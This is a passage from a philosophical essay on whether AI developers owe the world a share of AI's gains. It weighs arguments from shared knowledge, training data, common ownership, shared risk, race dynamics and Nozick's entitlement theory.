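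But a material benefit can make domination worse. If a foreign company supplied AI to every hospital in a country for free, patients might gain a great deal, but the company could threaten to withdraw the service whenever the government proposed to tax it. To avoid this, the country would need alternatives, such as a competing supplier or a model it could run on its own computers. It might reasonably choose a system it controlled even if the foreign one worked better. Concern about domination therefore supports sharing control of the technology at least as much as sharing its benefits.

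The remaining argument is that sharing AI could help make up for past wrongs such as colonialism and slavery, especially where they still hold back poorer countries. This could be a strong claim for particular peoples, but it isn't universal, because not everyone belongs to a group that suffered such a wrong. It also faces the non-identity problem described earlier, because most people now alive in former colonies would never have been born without colonialism. One answer is that the claim belongs to communities that have existed since before the wrong, or that people inherited it from ancestors who were never compensated.

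It is also unclear why AI companies should pay. Most of them didn't exist when European countries ruled their colonies, whereas the British and French states did. Those states could pay compensation from any revenue, so AI would matter mainly by increasing the revenue they have.

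## Is everyone owed a share because everyone helped to build it?

A more direct reason for AI companies to share is that they didn't build their systems alone. They relied on centuries of earlier science, on text and pictures that other people put online, and on metals from the ground. Each of these might give other people a claim to some of the proceeds, but for a different reason. A company that uses inherited knowledge may owe something to the people who keep science going. People who made the text and pictures or mined the metals may deserve payment for what they contributed. And if the earth belongs to everyone, whoever uses it may owe rent even to people who contributed nothing.

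### Taking from the common stock

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe inherited knowledge as a "global tree of knowledge" that each generation adds to. Einstein's general theory of relativity built on Newton's laws and explained things they couldn't, such as the precise orbit of Mercury. Modern computers use binary arithmetic and logic that Gottfried Leibniz and George Boole worked out long before anyone could build one. Without this inheritance, nobody could train a language model, however much money they had.

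Scientists have a norm about what to do with such an inheritance. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) called this norm "communism", with the quotation marks his own. *Normative Structure of Social Science* (Hillmert, 2021) explains that he meant scientific knowledge is a common good that scientists should share. Merton wrote that findings "are a product of social collaboration and are assigned to the community". The scientist who makes a discovery still gets personal credit for it.

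Merton was describing what scientists expect of each other, which doesn't show that companies must meet the same expectations. His norm also covers findings rather than money. A chemist who publishes a new reaction has complied with it, even if she later gets rich selling a product based on that reaction. Showing that companies owe the public something also requires a moral principle.

The principle usually cited is fair play, which comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and from Rawls. Under this principle, when people follow rules that limit their freedom for everyone's benefit, anyone who takes the benefits owes them similar restraint. Suppose a village agrees to ration water from its well during a drought. A man who drinks from the well but secretly waters his roses treats his neighbours unfairly, even if he never explicitly agreed to the rationing. Science works a little like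 this. Researchers give up the chance to keep their discoveries secret, and in return they can use everyone else's. A company that uses those discoveries and adds nothing is similarly taking the benefits without accepting the restraint.

### Nozick's public address system

Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) gives a famous counterexample. Some of your neighbours find a public address system and use it to entertain the neighbourhood. They assign each of the 365 adults, including you, a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to take it, because you might rather have had neither the entertainment nor the day's work. In another of his examples, someone throws books into people's houses and then demands payment for them.

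He applied the point to the language and institutions that everyone inherits from "long-forgotten people." In his view, benefiting from them doesn't create a "general floating debt" for present society to collect, because the beneficiaries never asked for them and the people demanding payment didn't provide them. Nobody can repay Newton, for example, and it isn't obvious why anyone alive today should collect on his behalf.

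Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and build commercial products from it, rather than passively receiving it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* outlines a similar distinction, drawn by the philosopher A. John Simmons, between receiving a benefit and accepting it. National defence protects people whether they want it or not, so they don't really accept it. But someone who calls the emergency services has chosen to use them and may owe something in return. An AI company that copies much of the public web is closer to the caller than to someone protected by national defence.

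It also easily passes a test that Nozick himself suggested, which is that people must, at the very least, gain more than they give up by doing their share. A year of broadcasts may not be worth a day's work to someone who would rather go hiking. But a company whose entire business depends on earlier science gains far more from that science than almost any reasonable contribution would cost.

Another objection is that people who build technology never chose to join the practice of science; they were born into a world that already had it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that this lack of consent casts doubt mainly on whether others may force people to contribute, not on whether fairness requires them to. The objection is even weaker for companies, which exist only because somebody decided to start them.

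The reply about active use is convincing, but it doesn't establish who is owed the debt. Under the principle of fair play, the company owes the people who did their part, such as scientists, teachers and the taxpayers who funded them. A subsistence farmer may not be among them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that science has a purpose, which Francis Bacon described in 1605 as "the relief of man's estate", so a fair contribution to science could include improving the farmer's life. She might gain a great deal from that. But suppose a court sentences a vandal to community service, and he spends it cooking lunch for pensioners. The pensioners benefit, but they would have no complaint if he had repaired a library instead. Likewise, if the company can settle its debt without helping the farmer, she has no complaint if it does so.

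### Is the inheritance a gift?

Some defenders of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, avoid this problem by treating the inheritance as a gift. *Ethically Justifiable* (2019), a reply to critics, describes most of the income in developed societies as "rents or gifts", many of them from ancestors, which people take in very unequal amounts through their economic activities. On this view, no "creator-keeper principle" applies to these gifts, and everyone should get a fair share, including the farmer, whether or not they helped. Nobody alive invented calculus, for example, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else.

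But everyone can use knowledge at once, unlike a house that several children inherit. A company that uses calculus leaves just as much calculus for everyone else. A critic could say that each person has already received the whole inheritance and can find it in a library. The best reply is that many people can't use what is in the library because they lack schooling, electricity or a computer. This is a good argument for giving them those things and a less direct one for giving them a share of a particular company's profits, although the profits could pay for the schools.

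### Do publishing and paying taxes settle the debt?

If an AI company owes a fair contribution, it could reasonably ask to choose the form of that contribution. The most obvious options are to publish its research and pay its taxes.

Published research has already contributed a lot. In 2017 researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and OpenAI and other rivals built on it. Companies later became more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Safety can be a good reason for secrecy, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept, but competition is a worse one for a company that relied on research that others had published.

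Even complete openness would mainly help those who already have expert staff and expensive computers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think a company would contribute more if it also spent some of its returns on the education and health of people who will sustain science in future. They cite research on "lost Einsteins", people who would probably have made important inventions if they had grown up with the means to do so. That is a reason to invest in poor children everywhere, though it is strongest for those most likely to become inventors.

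The company's best defence is that it contributes through taxes, which fund much basic research. A defender could add that every business uses inherited knowledge. A plumber depends on metallurgy and germ theory, but most people would say she has done her part if she pays her taxes and fixes the pipes. An AI company uses far more of this knowledge than she does, but if it is profitable it should also pay far more tax.

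The weakness of this defence is that the tax money need not reach everyone who helped. Suppose a company makes $10 billion in taxable profit in the United States and pays the federal rate of 21 per cent. That $2.1 billion helps to fund the American research, courts, roads and armed forces that the company relies on. None of it has to go to the Indian universities that trained some of its engineers, or to the volunteers who wrote the German Wikipedia. Taxes may therefore cover much of what the company owes at home but little of what it owes abroad.

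### What do companies owe for training data?

The case for payment is simpler when living people have supplied something specific. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) examines what AI companies take from the internet. It defines the digital commons as the material people share online, such as Wikipedia, free software and discussion forums, together with the cables, standards bodies and software that support it. The image generator Stable Diffusion learned from a collection of five billion images with accompanying text. Developers of the GPT models used Reddit users' votes to help select text, so even people who only voted contributed a little.

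Huang and Siddarth think that much of a model's value comes from the commons, while its makers may keep a disproportionate share of the profits. They leave open whether the makers must compensate contributors directly. Many contributors already benefit as users, because a free or cheap AI service can be worth much more to them than it costs.

Training data differs from most other inputs because companies have taken so much of it without paying. Paying a fair price normally settles what the buyer owes. For example, the baker who sold Einstein bread was not owed a share in relativity. To claim a share in AI, people who were paid, such as miners and chip designers, must therefore argue that the price was unfair, while a blogger whose posts were used to train a model can point out that the company paid nothing.

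Her claim is weaker if she gave her work away. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text, even commercially, as long as they credit the source and share any adaptation on the same terms. An editor who accepted those terms in 2008 can't easily demand a fee now. She can object if companies ignore the terms, and she might fairly add that nobody in 2008 expected her work to help build a product that could replace her.

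She also has reason to complain if AI damages what she helped to create. Huang and Siddarth warn that people may stop visiting or contributing to websites once a chatbot answers their questions, while inaccurate AI text fills the web. Bots wrote most of the articles in the Cebuano and Swedish editions of Wikipedia, and training on such text can make a model worse. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) describes growing strain between AI and the commons, due partly to financial burdens. A company that damages a shared resource ought to help repair it. It could pay some of the hosting costs or, as Huang and Siddarth suggest, contribute high-quality data. But this duty to maintain the commons would not require the company to pay every person on Earth.

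Paying individual contributors would be difficult too. Huang and Siddarth note that much of the public web is hard to trace to an owner, that payments would favour whoever had posted most, and that large publishers could change their contracts to collect the money themselves. Suppose a company set aside $2 billion a year to pay contributors for ten trillion words of training text, or two cents per hundred words. Someone who had never been online would get nothing, someone who had posted 50,000 words would get $10 a year, a novelist with a million words would get $200, and a newspaper with an archive of a billion words would get $200,000.

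The best-known payment so far has followed a similar pattern. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully purchased books was legal, so Anthropic was paying because it had downloaded pirated copies, not because the books had made its model better.

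### How much of an income does society produce?

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, thought that people owe society far more than a royalty. His *UBI and Flat Tax* begins with the gap between rich and poor countries. Laziness can't explain it, so he attributes most of it to "social capital". By this he mainly means stored knowledge, including technology and the skills of organising and governing, but also the advantages of belonging to a particular society. He concludes that social capital produces about 90 per cent of income in countries like the United States.

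Simon writes that one could therefore argue for a flat income tax of 90 per cent to return this wealth to "its real owners". He thought even a 70 per cent tax would be enough to fund every government programme in the United States and pay each inhabitant about $8,000 a year. The original recipients would keep 30 per cent of their income, roughly three times what he guessed they had earned.

His comparison is good evidence that Americans would be much poorer without the society around them, but it doesn't show that they earned only a tenth of their income. Suppose a baker can make 100 loaves a day with an oven and 10 over an open fire. Without the oven, 90 per cent of the bread would be lost, and without the baker all of it would, so by this method the oven deserves 90 per cent of the credit and the baker deserves 100 per cent. Measuring what would be lost without each contributor therefore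 can't settle how to divide what they produce together.

Deleting one person's posts from the training data would make no noticeable difference to a model, so each contributor, taken alone, seems to deserve nothing. Yet if developers deleted everyone's posts, there might be no useful model left. Any division of the proceeds among contributors will have to rely partly on convention, because there is no purely technical way to determine how much each person produced.

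Simon's joint owners are also members of a single society. He leaves aside questions of justice between nations, observing only that rich countries could help others fairly cheaply by exporting knowledge. It is strange to limit ownership to one society if the knowledge behind American incomes came from all over the world. If that knowledge consists largely of American laws and ways of organising companies, a farmer in Chad didn't help to create it. Either way, the 90 per cent figure supports high taxes within rich countries better than it supports the universal benefit claim.

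### Infants and islanders

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, reject almost all contact with outsiders. They haven't written anything online, paid taxes to a government that funds research, or mined cobalt. Newborn babies haven't done any of these things either. If people have a claim to AI's benefits because they helped to produce them, it is hard to see how the islanders or newborns could have one.

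Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace all the contributions to modern technology, so the best practical way to repay them is to make sure that everyone benefits. This is sensible where the records are poor. A restaurant may pool its tips because working out who earned each one would take too long, even though some waiters will get a little more than they should. But it shares the tips only among its own staff. Similarly, we don't need detailed records to know that a newborn didn't help to train a model. Including her may be the simplest policy, but leaving her out would not deprive her of anything she had earned.

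For children, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest appealing to the future health of science instead. Most children will eventually contribute something, but some never will, perhaps because of a severe disability or an early death. A claim that is supposed to belong to everyone can't depend on whether each person contributes.

The argument from contribution also favours unequal shares. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher John Broome, who holds that stronger claims require more satisfaction than weaker ones, although weaker claims still require some. So a person who edited thousands of Wikipedia articles should receive more than someone who corrected one spelling mistake. The universal benefit claim allows this. But the people who contribute most tend to have a good education and a fast internet connection, so the argument would often direct money away from those with the greatest need.

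### Does the earth belong to everyone?

A baby can own something she did nothing to create. The Basic Income Earth Network explains that every man, woman and child in Alaska receives a yearly dividend as a joint owner of the state's oil. Alaska ratified a constitution in 1956 that recognised joint ownership of unoccupied land and natural resources, and North America's largest oil reserve was discovered on public land there eleven years later. Some philosophers doubt that there is a good reason for a baby in Alaska to get a dividend when a baby in Chad gets none.

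The revolutionary writer Thomas Paine made the classic argument in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He held that the earth in its uncultivated state is the common property of the human race, and that a farmer owns the improvements she makes but owes the community a ground rent for the land. Paine wanted to use a tax on inheritances to pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50. The rich would get the payments too, because he considered them a right and not charity.

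Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), extends the idea to the whole world. He thinks each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources, so anyone who takes more than their share must pay into a global fund for everyone else. Mathias Risse's view in *On Global Justice* (2012) is less demanding. He also thinks humanity owns the earth collectively, but concludes that each person should have an equal opportunity to use its resources to meet their basic needs, not an equal share of the resources' value.

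These views would produce very different payments. Suppose AI companies take in $2 trillion a year, and the untouched land, metals and fuel that go into their products account for 2 per cent of that. Steiner's fund would collect $40 billion, enough to pay $5 a year to each of eight billion people. Under Risse's view, people who could already meet their basic needs would have no claim to a payment, leaving more for those who couldn't.

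The 2 per cent figure is invented, but raw materials probably account for only a small part of AI's value. Silicon is one of the most common elements in the earth's crust, and chips are expensive mainly because making them takes extraordinary skill and machinery. Common ownership of the earth therefore gives everyone, including the infants and islanders, a claim, but only a small one. The claim also isn't specific to AI, since an aluminium smelter would probably owe much more for each dollar it earns.

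The claim would be much larger if knowledge belonged to humanity as well. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that René Cassin, a French jurist who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, saw science as part of the common heritage of mankind. Risse makes a related argument about essential medicines, accepting intellectual property only as far as it is needed to compensate and motivate inventors. But a claim based on shared knowledge faces the earlier difficulty that a company can use knowledge without taking it away from anyone.

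### Goods meant for all

The Catholic Church has long taught that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, a principle it calls the universal destination of goods. It accepts private property but teaches that owners must use it with other people's needs in mind. On this view, a farmer owns a field and has duties attached to it, whereas on Steiner's view other people own part of the field's value.

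The principle covers more than land. In *Centesimus Annus* (1991), an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), John Paul II described know-how, technology and skill as a form of ownership that was becoming no less important than land. Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's publication notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution by defending both private property and workers' right to a fair wage. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the new encyclical to support the ideas that human rights follow from human dignity and that humanity owns natural resources in common.

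Applied to AI, the universal destination of goods would allow a company to own its model and profit from it, but not to ignore people who lack what the model could provide. This comes close to the universal benefit claim, and it covers everything of value in the model, whereas Steiner's fund would cover only the raw materials. But the principle doesn't specify how much the company should share, and someone who doubts that God intended the earth for everyone will want another reason to accept it.

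Human solidarity might be that reason. People who feel solidarity support each other as members of the same group, without tracking who has contributed what. Most families work this way, and parents feed a baby regardless of what she contributes. The Universal Declaration extends the idea to everyone when it calls on people to act towards one another "in a spirit of brotherhood". The islanders and the newborn are as human as anyone else, so solidarity includes them more easily than the argument from contribution does.

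However, members of a family share a life and expect help from each other, which is much less true of eight billion strangers. A company's owner could agree that he belongs to the same species as everyone else and still ask why he owes them part of his profits. Solidarity explains well why many people want to share, but it gives people who don't already feel it little reason to do so.

### What became of the common heritage of mankind?

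Governments have tried to write common ownership into law for two places that nobody owned. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970 with no votes against, and governments included it in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982 and in force since 1994. Under the convention, no country may claim the seabed beyond national limits, and an International Seabed Authority must share the financial benefits of mining there fairly, with particular regard for developing countries. The Moon Agreement of 1979 uses the same phrase for the Moon. It calls for sharing the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to the Moon's exploration.

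| | Deep seabed | Moon | Alaska's oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Humanity | Humanity | The people of Alaska |
| Who accepted the rule | About 170 members, but not the United States | 17 countries, but not the United States, Russia or China | The state of Alaska |
| Paid out by the end of 2025 | Nothing from mining | Nothing | A dividend every year since 1982 |

Nobody has yet mined either place commercially, so the empty accounts don't prove that anyone has broken a promise. By 2025 the Seabed Authority had issued about thirty exploration contracts, but its members were still negotiating the rules for extraction. That April, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, without going through the Authority.

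The dispute over technology is more relevant to what might happen with AI. Under the original seabed treaty, mining companies had to make their technology available on commercial terms to the Authority's own mining enterprise and, in some cases, to developing countries. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries didn't ratify. These countries had said that the seabed belonged to everyone, but they were unwilling to make their companies transfer the technology for mining it. In 1994 governments agreed to drop the compulsory transfers, along with limits on production, and most rich countries then joined.

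A similar treaty for AI would be harder to agree on, because the most capable models already belong to companies in a few countries. Alaska can pay its residents because the state owns the land and charges oil companies for what they take from it. No institution owns AI on behalf of humanity, and the countries that would have to create one have the most to lose.

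## Does shared risk, or not knowing who will win, support sharing the gains?

The people of North Sentinel Island did nothing to build AI, but an AI system that killed everyone on Earth would kill them too. That danger might give them a claim to a share of the gains, which the argument from contribution can't. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. They think fairness requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well, because whoever builds superintelligence puts her life at risk. They call this goal "universal benefit". It covers everyone alive at the time of the transition to superintelligence and anyone else the transition could harm.

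Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the views people already hold, rather than defending a particular theory of justice. Someone who cares about equality, whether a lot or only a little, might have reason to care more, because everyone faces the danger, the gains could be vast, and nobody yet knows who will hold them. By contrast, none of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments relies on people's exposure to the danger.

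### Payment for a risk that never came true

Compensation normally follows harm, as when a factory poisons a well and its owner pays the people who got sick. That can't justify sharing the gains from AI, because bystanders won't have been harmed if AI goes well, and nobody can compensate them if it kills them. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers would consider arranging payment for the risk itself. They think this matters most when the victims would be dead or those responsible couldn't afford to pay. Under this principle, bystanders would have a claim even if AI never harmed them. Miners likewise keep their danger pay when they come home unhurt, although they agreed to the risk and the bystanders didn't.

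A payment out of the eventual gains may come too late for some people. Someone who lives through the dangerous years but dies in a car crash before the money arrives has borne the same risk as everyone else and gets nothing for it. To compensate such people, a company would have to start paying while it was still imposing the risk.

The principle could also discourage useful work. Suppose a laboratory expects to make $0.5 billion from a project that gives other people $10 billion in benefits and imposes $1 billion in expected harm. If it has to pay for the harm and gets no credit for the benefits, it will expect to lose $0.5 billion and cancel the project, and the world will miss out on a net gain of $9.5 billion. Bostrom and colleagues warn about this problem, which implies that benefits that reach people anyway, such as cheaper medicine, should count towards what the laboratory owes them.

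The payment that would match the risk is hard to determine. Suppose a person would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000. At that rate, a 1 per cent chance would cost $100,000 per person, and paying eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, about ten times the world's economic output in 2017. Someone living on $3 a day might accept the one-in-10,000 risk for $10. Paying poor people less would reduce the total but put a much lower price on their lives, a problem that equal payments avoid.

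Even $800 trillion might become affordable if the world economy grew enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of its output would pay every person $40,000 a year, or $100,000 over two and a half years. In 2017, the same share would have given each person only about $530. World output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace it would take two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson thinks doublings could come every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives.

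If a state became rich enough to give the whole world an excellent quality of life for 0.1 per cent of its income, whether it gave anything would matter much more than whether it gave 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. However cheap sharing became, a winner who cared nothing for other people would still give nothing, which is a reason to get a commitment in advance.

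### Can a share of the gains make the risk permissible?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people who already exist are counted. For example, if a person has 40 years left, but would live for 1,000 years if superintelligence went well and die at once if it didn't, developing it raises her life expectancy at any risk below 96 per cent.

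This calculation only works for people who get the treatment. The girl in Azerbaijan bears the same risk as everyone else, but she gains no extra years if she never receives the medicine that superintelligence makes possible. Anyone who defends the gamble as good for existing people therefore has to explain how its benefits will reach them.

Surgeons also need consent, even for an operation that would help the patient. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65. People might refuse the bargain because they think the odds are worse than Bostrom's models allow, or because they care more about their grandchildren than about living for centuries. A larger payment wouldn't address either reason, and people can't avoid the risk by moving.

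However, nobody can get consent for every risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and if each pedestrian had a veto, there would be no cars. People would also die if a veto on AI delayed a cure for a fatal disease. Driving seems acceptable because each journey adds very little risk, traffic laws limit that risk, and almost everyone benefits from having roads, including pedestrians who need an ambulance. If only one family were allowed to drive, everyone else would have a much stronger complaint.

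So sharing the benefits can help make an imposed risk permissible, but it isn't enough on its own. A driver who runs red lights can't justify endangering pedestrians by offering them a lift. Likewise, a company that took a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would need a far better defence than a promise to share its profits. If it succeeded, the people who had objected would still be entitled to a share, and accepting it wouldn't mean they had agreed to the risk.

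AI could also make consent easier to obtain and less meaningful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that an agreement might then count only if the person had their own qualified AI adviser.

### Two rivals who don't know who will win

Uncertainty about who will win gives people a more self-interested reason to share. Extra money matters less to the rich, so it makes sense to give up part of a possible fortune to avoid ending up with almost nothing. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that something like insurance would generally benefit people while the winner is unknown. They think the same is true of power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives.

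Suppose two countries are racing to build AGI. Without an agreement, the winner ends up with 100 and the loser with 1. They could agree that the winner will pay the loser 20, leaving them with 80 and 21. The total is 101 either way.

As in the earlier worked example, let the natural logarithm of wealth measure well-being. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a country would find equally attractive. At even odds, that amount is √(100 × 1) = 10 without the agreement and √(80 × 21) ≈ 41 with it, so both countries should sign. The agreement is less attractive to a country that thinks it is likely to win.

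| A country's estimate of its own chance of winning | Certain equivalent without the agreement | Certain equivalent with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 24 |
| 50% | 10 | 41 |
| 90% | 63 | 70 |
| 95% | 79 | 75 |

A country that puts its chance of winning at *p* is indifferent when:

*p* ln 100 + (1 − *p*) ln 1 = *p* ln 80 + (1 − *p*) ln 21

This gives a *p* of about 0.93, so a country that puts its chance above 93 per cent will refuse. It might accept a smaller transfer. At 95 per cent it would agree to a transfer of nearly 13, but at 99 per cent it would agree to almost nothing. The trailing country therefore has the most to gain from reaching an agreement before a clear leader emerges.

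Overconfidence could prevent an agreement even then. If both countries put their own chance of winning at 95 per cent, at least one must be badly wrong, but both will refuse. A company that cares only about its average result would also refuse this agreement if it thought its chance was better than even. Its investors may care little about insurance if they also own shares in its rivals. Bostrom and colleagues point out that not everyone can protect themselves this way, because some AI companies don't sell shares to the public and a country may depend heavily on one industry.

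A country can gain from signing even if it distrusts its rival. At even odds of winning, a country that meant to keep its own promise would gain if it thought its rival was more than about 7 per cent likely to do the same. Being left with only 1 after losing is so bad that even an unreliable promise of 20 more is valuable.

### When prudence runs out

Self-interest explains why the countries would sign the agreement but not why the winner would later pay. By then it knows it has won, and it would be better off keeping 100 than 80. It would pay only if it had a moral reason to keep its promise or if someone could force it to.

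If the countries never signed anything, the winner can say that it made no promise. Suppose your house survives the summer and an insurance company bills you for a policy you never bought. You don't owe the money, even if buying the policy would have been wise. Similarly, even if a company would once have benefited from an agreement to share, that doesn't by itself give anyone a claim on its profits.

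Insurance also does little for those who were never likely to win. Suppose one country has a 99 per cent chance of winning and the other has 1 per cent. If each traded the gamble for its average result, the stronger country would get 99.01 and the weaker one 1.99. Both would be better off, since the gamble is worth about 95.5 to the stronger country and 1.05 to the weaker one. But the weaker country would still be much poorer than the stronger one, and a farmer in Malawi with no chance of owning a leading AI company would have nothing to trade.

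Giving the farmer a substantial share requires people to set aside the real odds and choose rules as if any of them might turn out to be her, much as Rawls asked people to choose principles without knowing their own place in society. That may well be the right way to think about fairness, but people would have to accept it for moral reasons, because the argument from self-interest applies only to parties that have something to lose by refusing.

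### Would sharing make the race safer?

An agreement to share also makes winning less valuable, which could give rivals less reason to neglect safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled teams that skimp on safety to finish first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a pledge by the winner to give a fixed share of its prize to good causes.

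In the model, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is also the probability of avoiding disaster. "Enmity" measures how bad it is for a rival to win, from 0 if that is as good as winning oneself to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. When the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's best choice is:

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

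If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Now suppose the winner must give half the prize to causes that the teams value 80 per cent as much as having the money themselves. By Bova and colleagues' formula, this lowers the effective enmity to about 0.28. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls to 28 per cent. The leader's own expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.65, because it is much more likely to avoid disaster and benefit from the share it keeps.

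This gives a known leader a reason to share that was missing from the two-country example, where the agreement only moved money between the countries. Bova and colleagues find that a pledge is often easier to agree on once everybody knows who is ahead, which partly offsets the advantage of agreeing early. They still advise against waiting, because persuading every competitor to join could take a long time. A leader with a big enough advantage will refuse. In this example, a leader ahead by 0.5 would already choose full safety, so the pledge would cost it money without making it any safer.

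A more recent model suggests that sharing would help but wouldn't be enough. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI laboratories competing for a prize worth half of the industry's final value. Gan sets the model so that racing produces a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the prize is only a quarter of the industry's value, the chance falls to 48.7 per cent. A common limit on the computing power each laboratory uses to make AI more capable reduces it to 6 per cent. These percentages illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts. Gan doesn't model a promise to share profits, though such a promise could shrink the prize.

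In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster. Sharing would reduce that gain. Publishing every research finding immediately would end the contest, since nobody could get ahead, but it would also help foreign rivals and could spread dangerous capabilities.

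Some evidence suggests that real people behave roughly as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People guaranteed a share of the gains would lose less by falling behind, so they might be more willing to choose safety, but this is an inference from the experiment, which did not establish it.

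All of this depends on the winner keeping its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a large enough windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A promise to share profits may also fail to address what rivals fear most. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If they fear that the rival will use superintelligence to dominate them, a fifth of its profits won't reassure them. They would want limits on what the winner could do, or a share of control over the system.

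## Do inventors, owners or nations have a right to keep the benefits?

Most of the arguments so far are based on what other people need, lack or have risked, and have little to do with how a company got its money. A company that built AGI could reply that it has already paid everyone it owes. Its engineers accepted the salaries it offered, its investors risked their own savings, and its customers chose to subscribe. If all those deals were fair, it isn't obvious why anyone else should have a claim on the proceeds.

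### Nozick's entitlement theory

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick turned this reply into a theory of justice. According to his entitlement theory, whether people may keep what they have depends entirely on how they got it. Its three principles cover acquiring things that nobody owned before, transferring them by sale, gift or bequest, and correcting past thefts and frauds. People who got what they have in line with these principles are entitled under them to all of it, however unequal the result.

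Robert Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. If money is first divided in whatever way you think is fair, and a million fans then each pay Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play, he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. But the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way. Similarly, if 100 million people pay $20 a month for an AI model, the company that owns it takes in $24 billion a year, and a farmer in Malawi still has everything she had before. To restore the original division, a government would have to keep undoing payments that people wanted to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he accepted only a minimal state, which protects life, liberty, property and contracts. Such a state could not tax the company to help the farmer.

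The theory needs an account of how people first come to own things. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that people acquire unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick questioned this, asking whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make you the owner of the sea or just waste your juice. He also asked why improving a thing should earn you all of it rather than only the value you added.

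Locke allowed people to claim something only if they left "enough and as good" for others, a limit known as his proviso. Read strictly, it could rule out owning any kind of land that eventually runs out. Whoever takes the last plot leaves the next person with nothing to claim, so he may not take it. But then the person before him took the last permitted plot and so wronged him, and so on back to the first owner. Nozick therefore preferred a weaker version, under which you may claim a thing as long as losing the freedom to use it doesn't make others worse off. Losing the chance to claim a plot of your own doesn't count as being made worse off, and neither does losing customers to a competitor.

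Nozick thought owners would almost never violate this version, because private property makes societies so much more productive. His exceptions are close to catastrophes, such as when someone owns the only water hole in a desert. That owner may not charge whatever he likes, even if his became the only one because the others dried up.

### Is an AI developer like a medical researcher?

Nozick contrasts the water hole with a medical researcher who makes an effective drug from easily available chemicals and will sell it only on her own terms. Some patients may die as a result. But others could have bought the same chemicals, and the drug wouldn't exist without her, so Nozick concludes that she hasn't made anyone worse off by depriving them of something. He compares her to the only surgeon who can perform a certain operation. The surgeon eats ordinary food to stay alive, but that doesn't give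 his patients a claim on his work.

An AI developer looks more like the researcher than the owner of the water hole. Its model wouldn't exist without its work, and the text it used for training is still available to everyone else. If the developer left the finished model unused, most people would be no worse off than before it was built.

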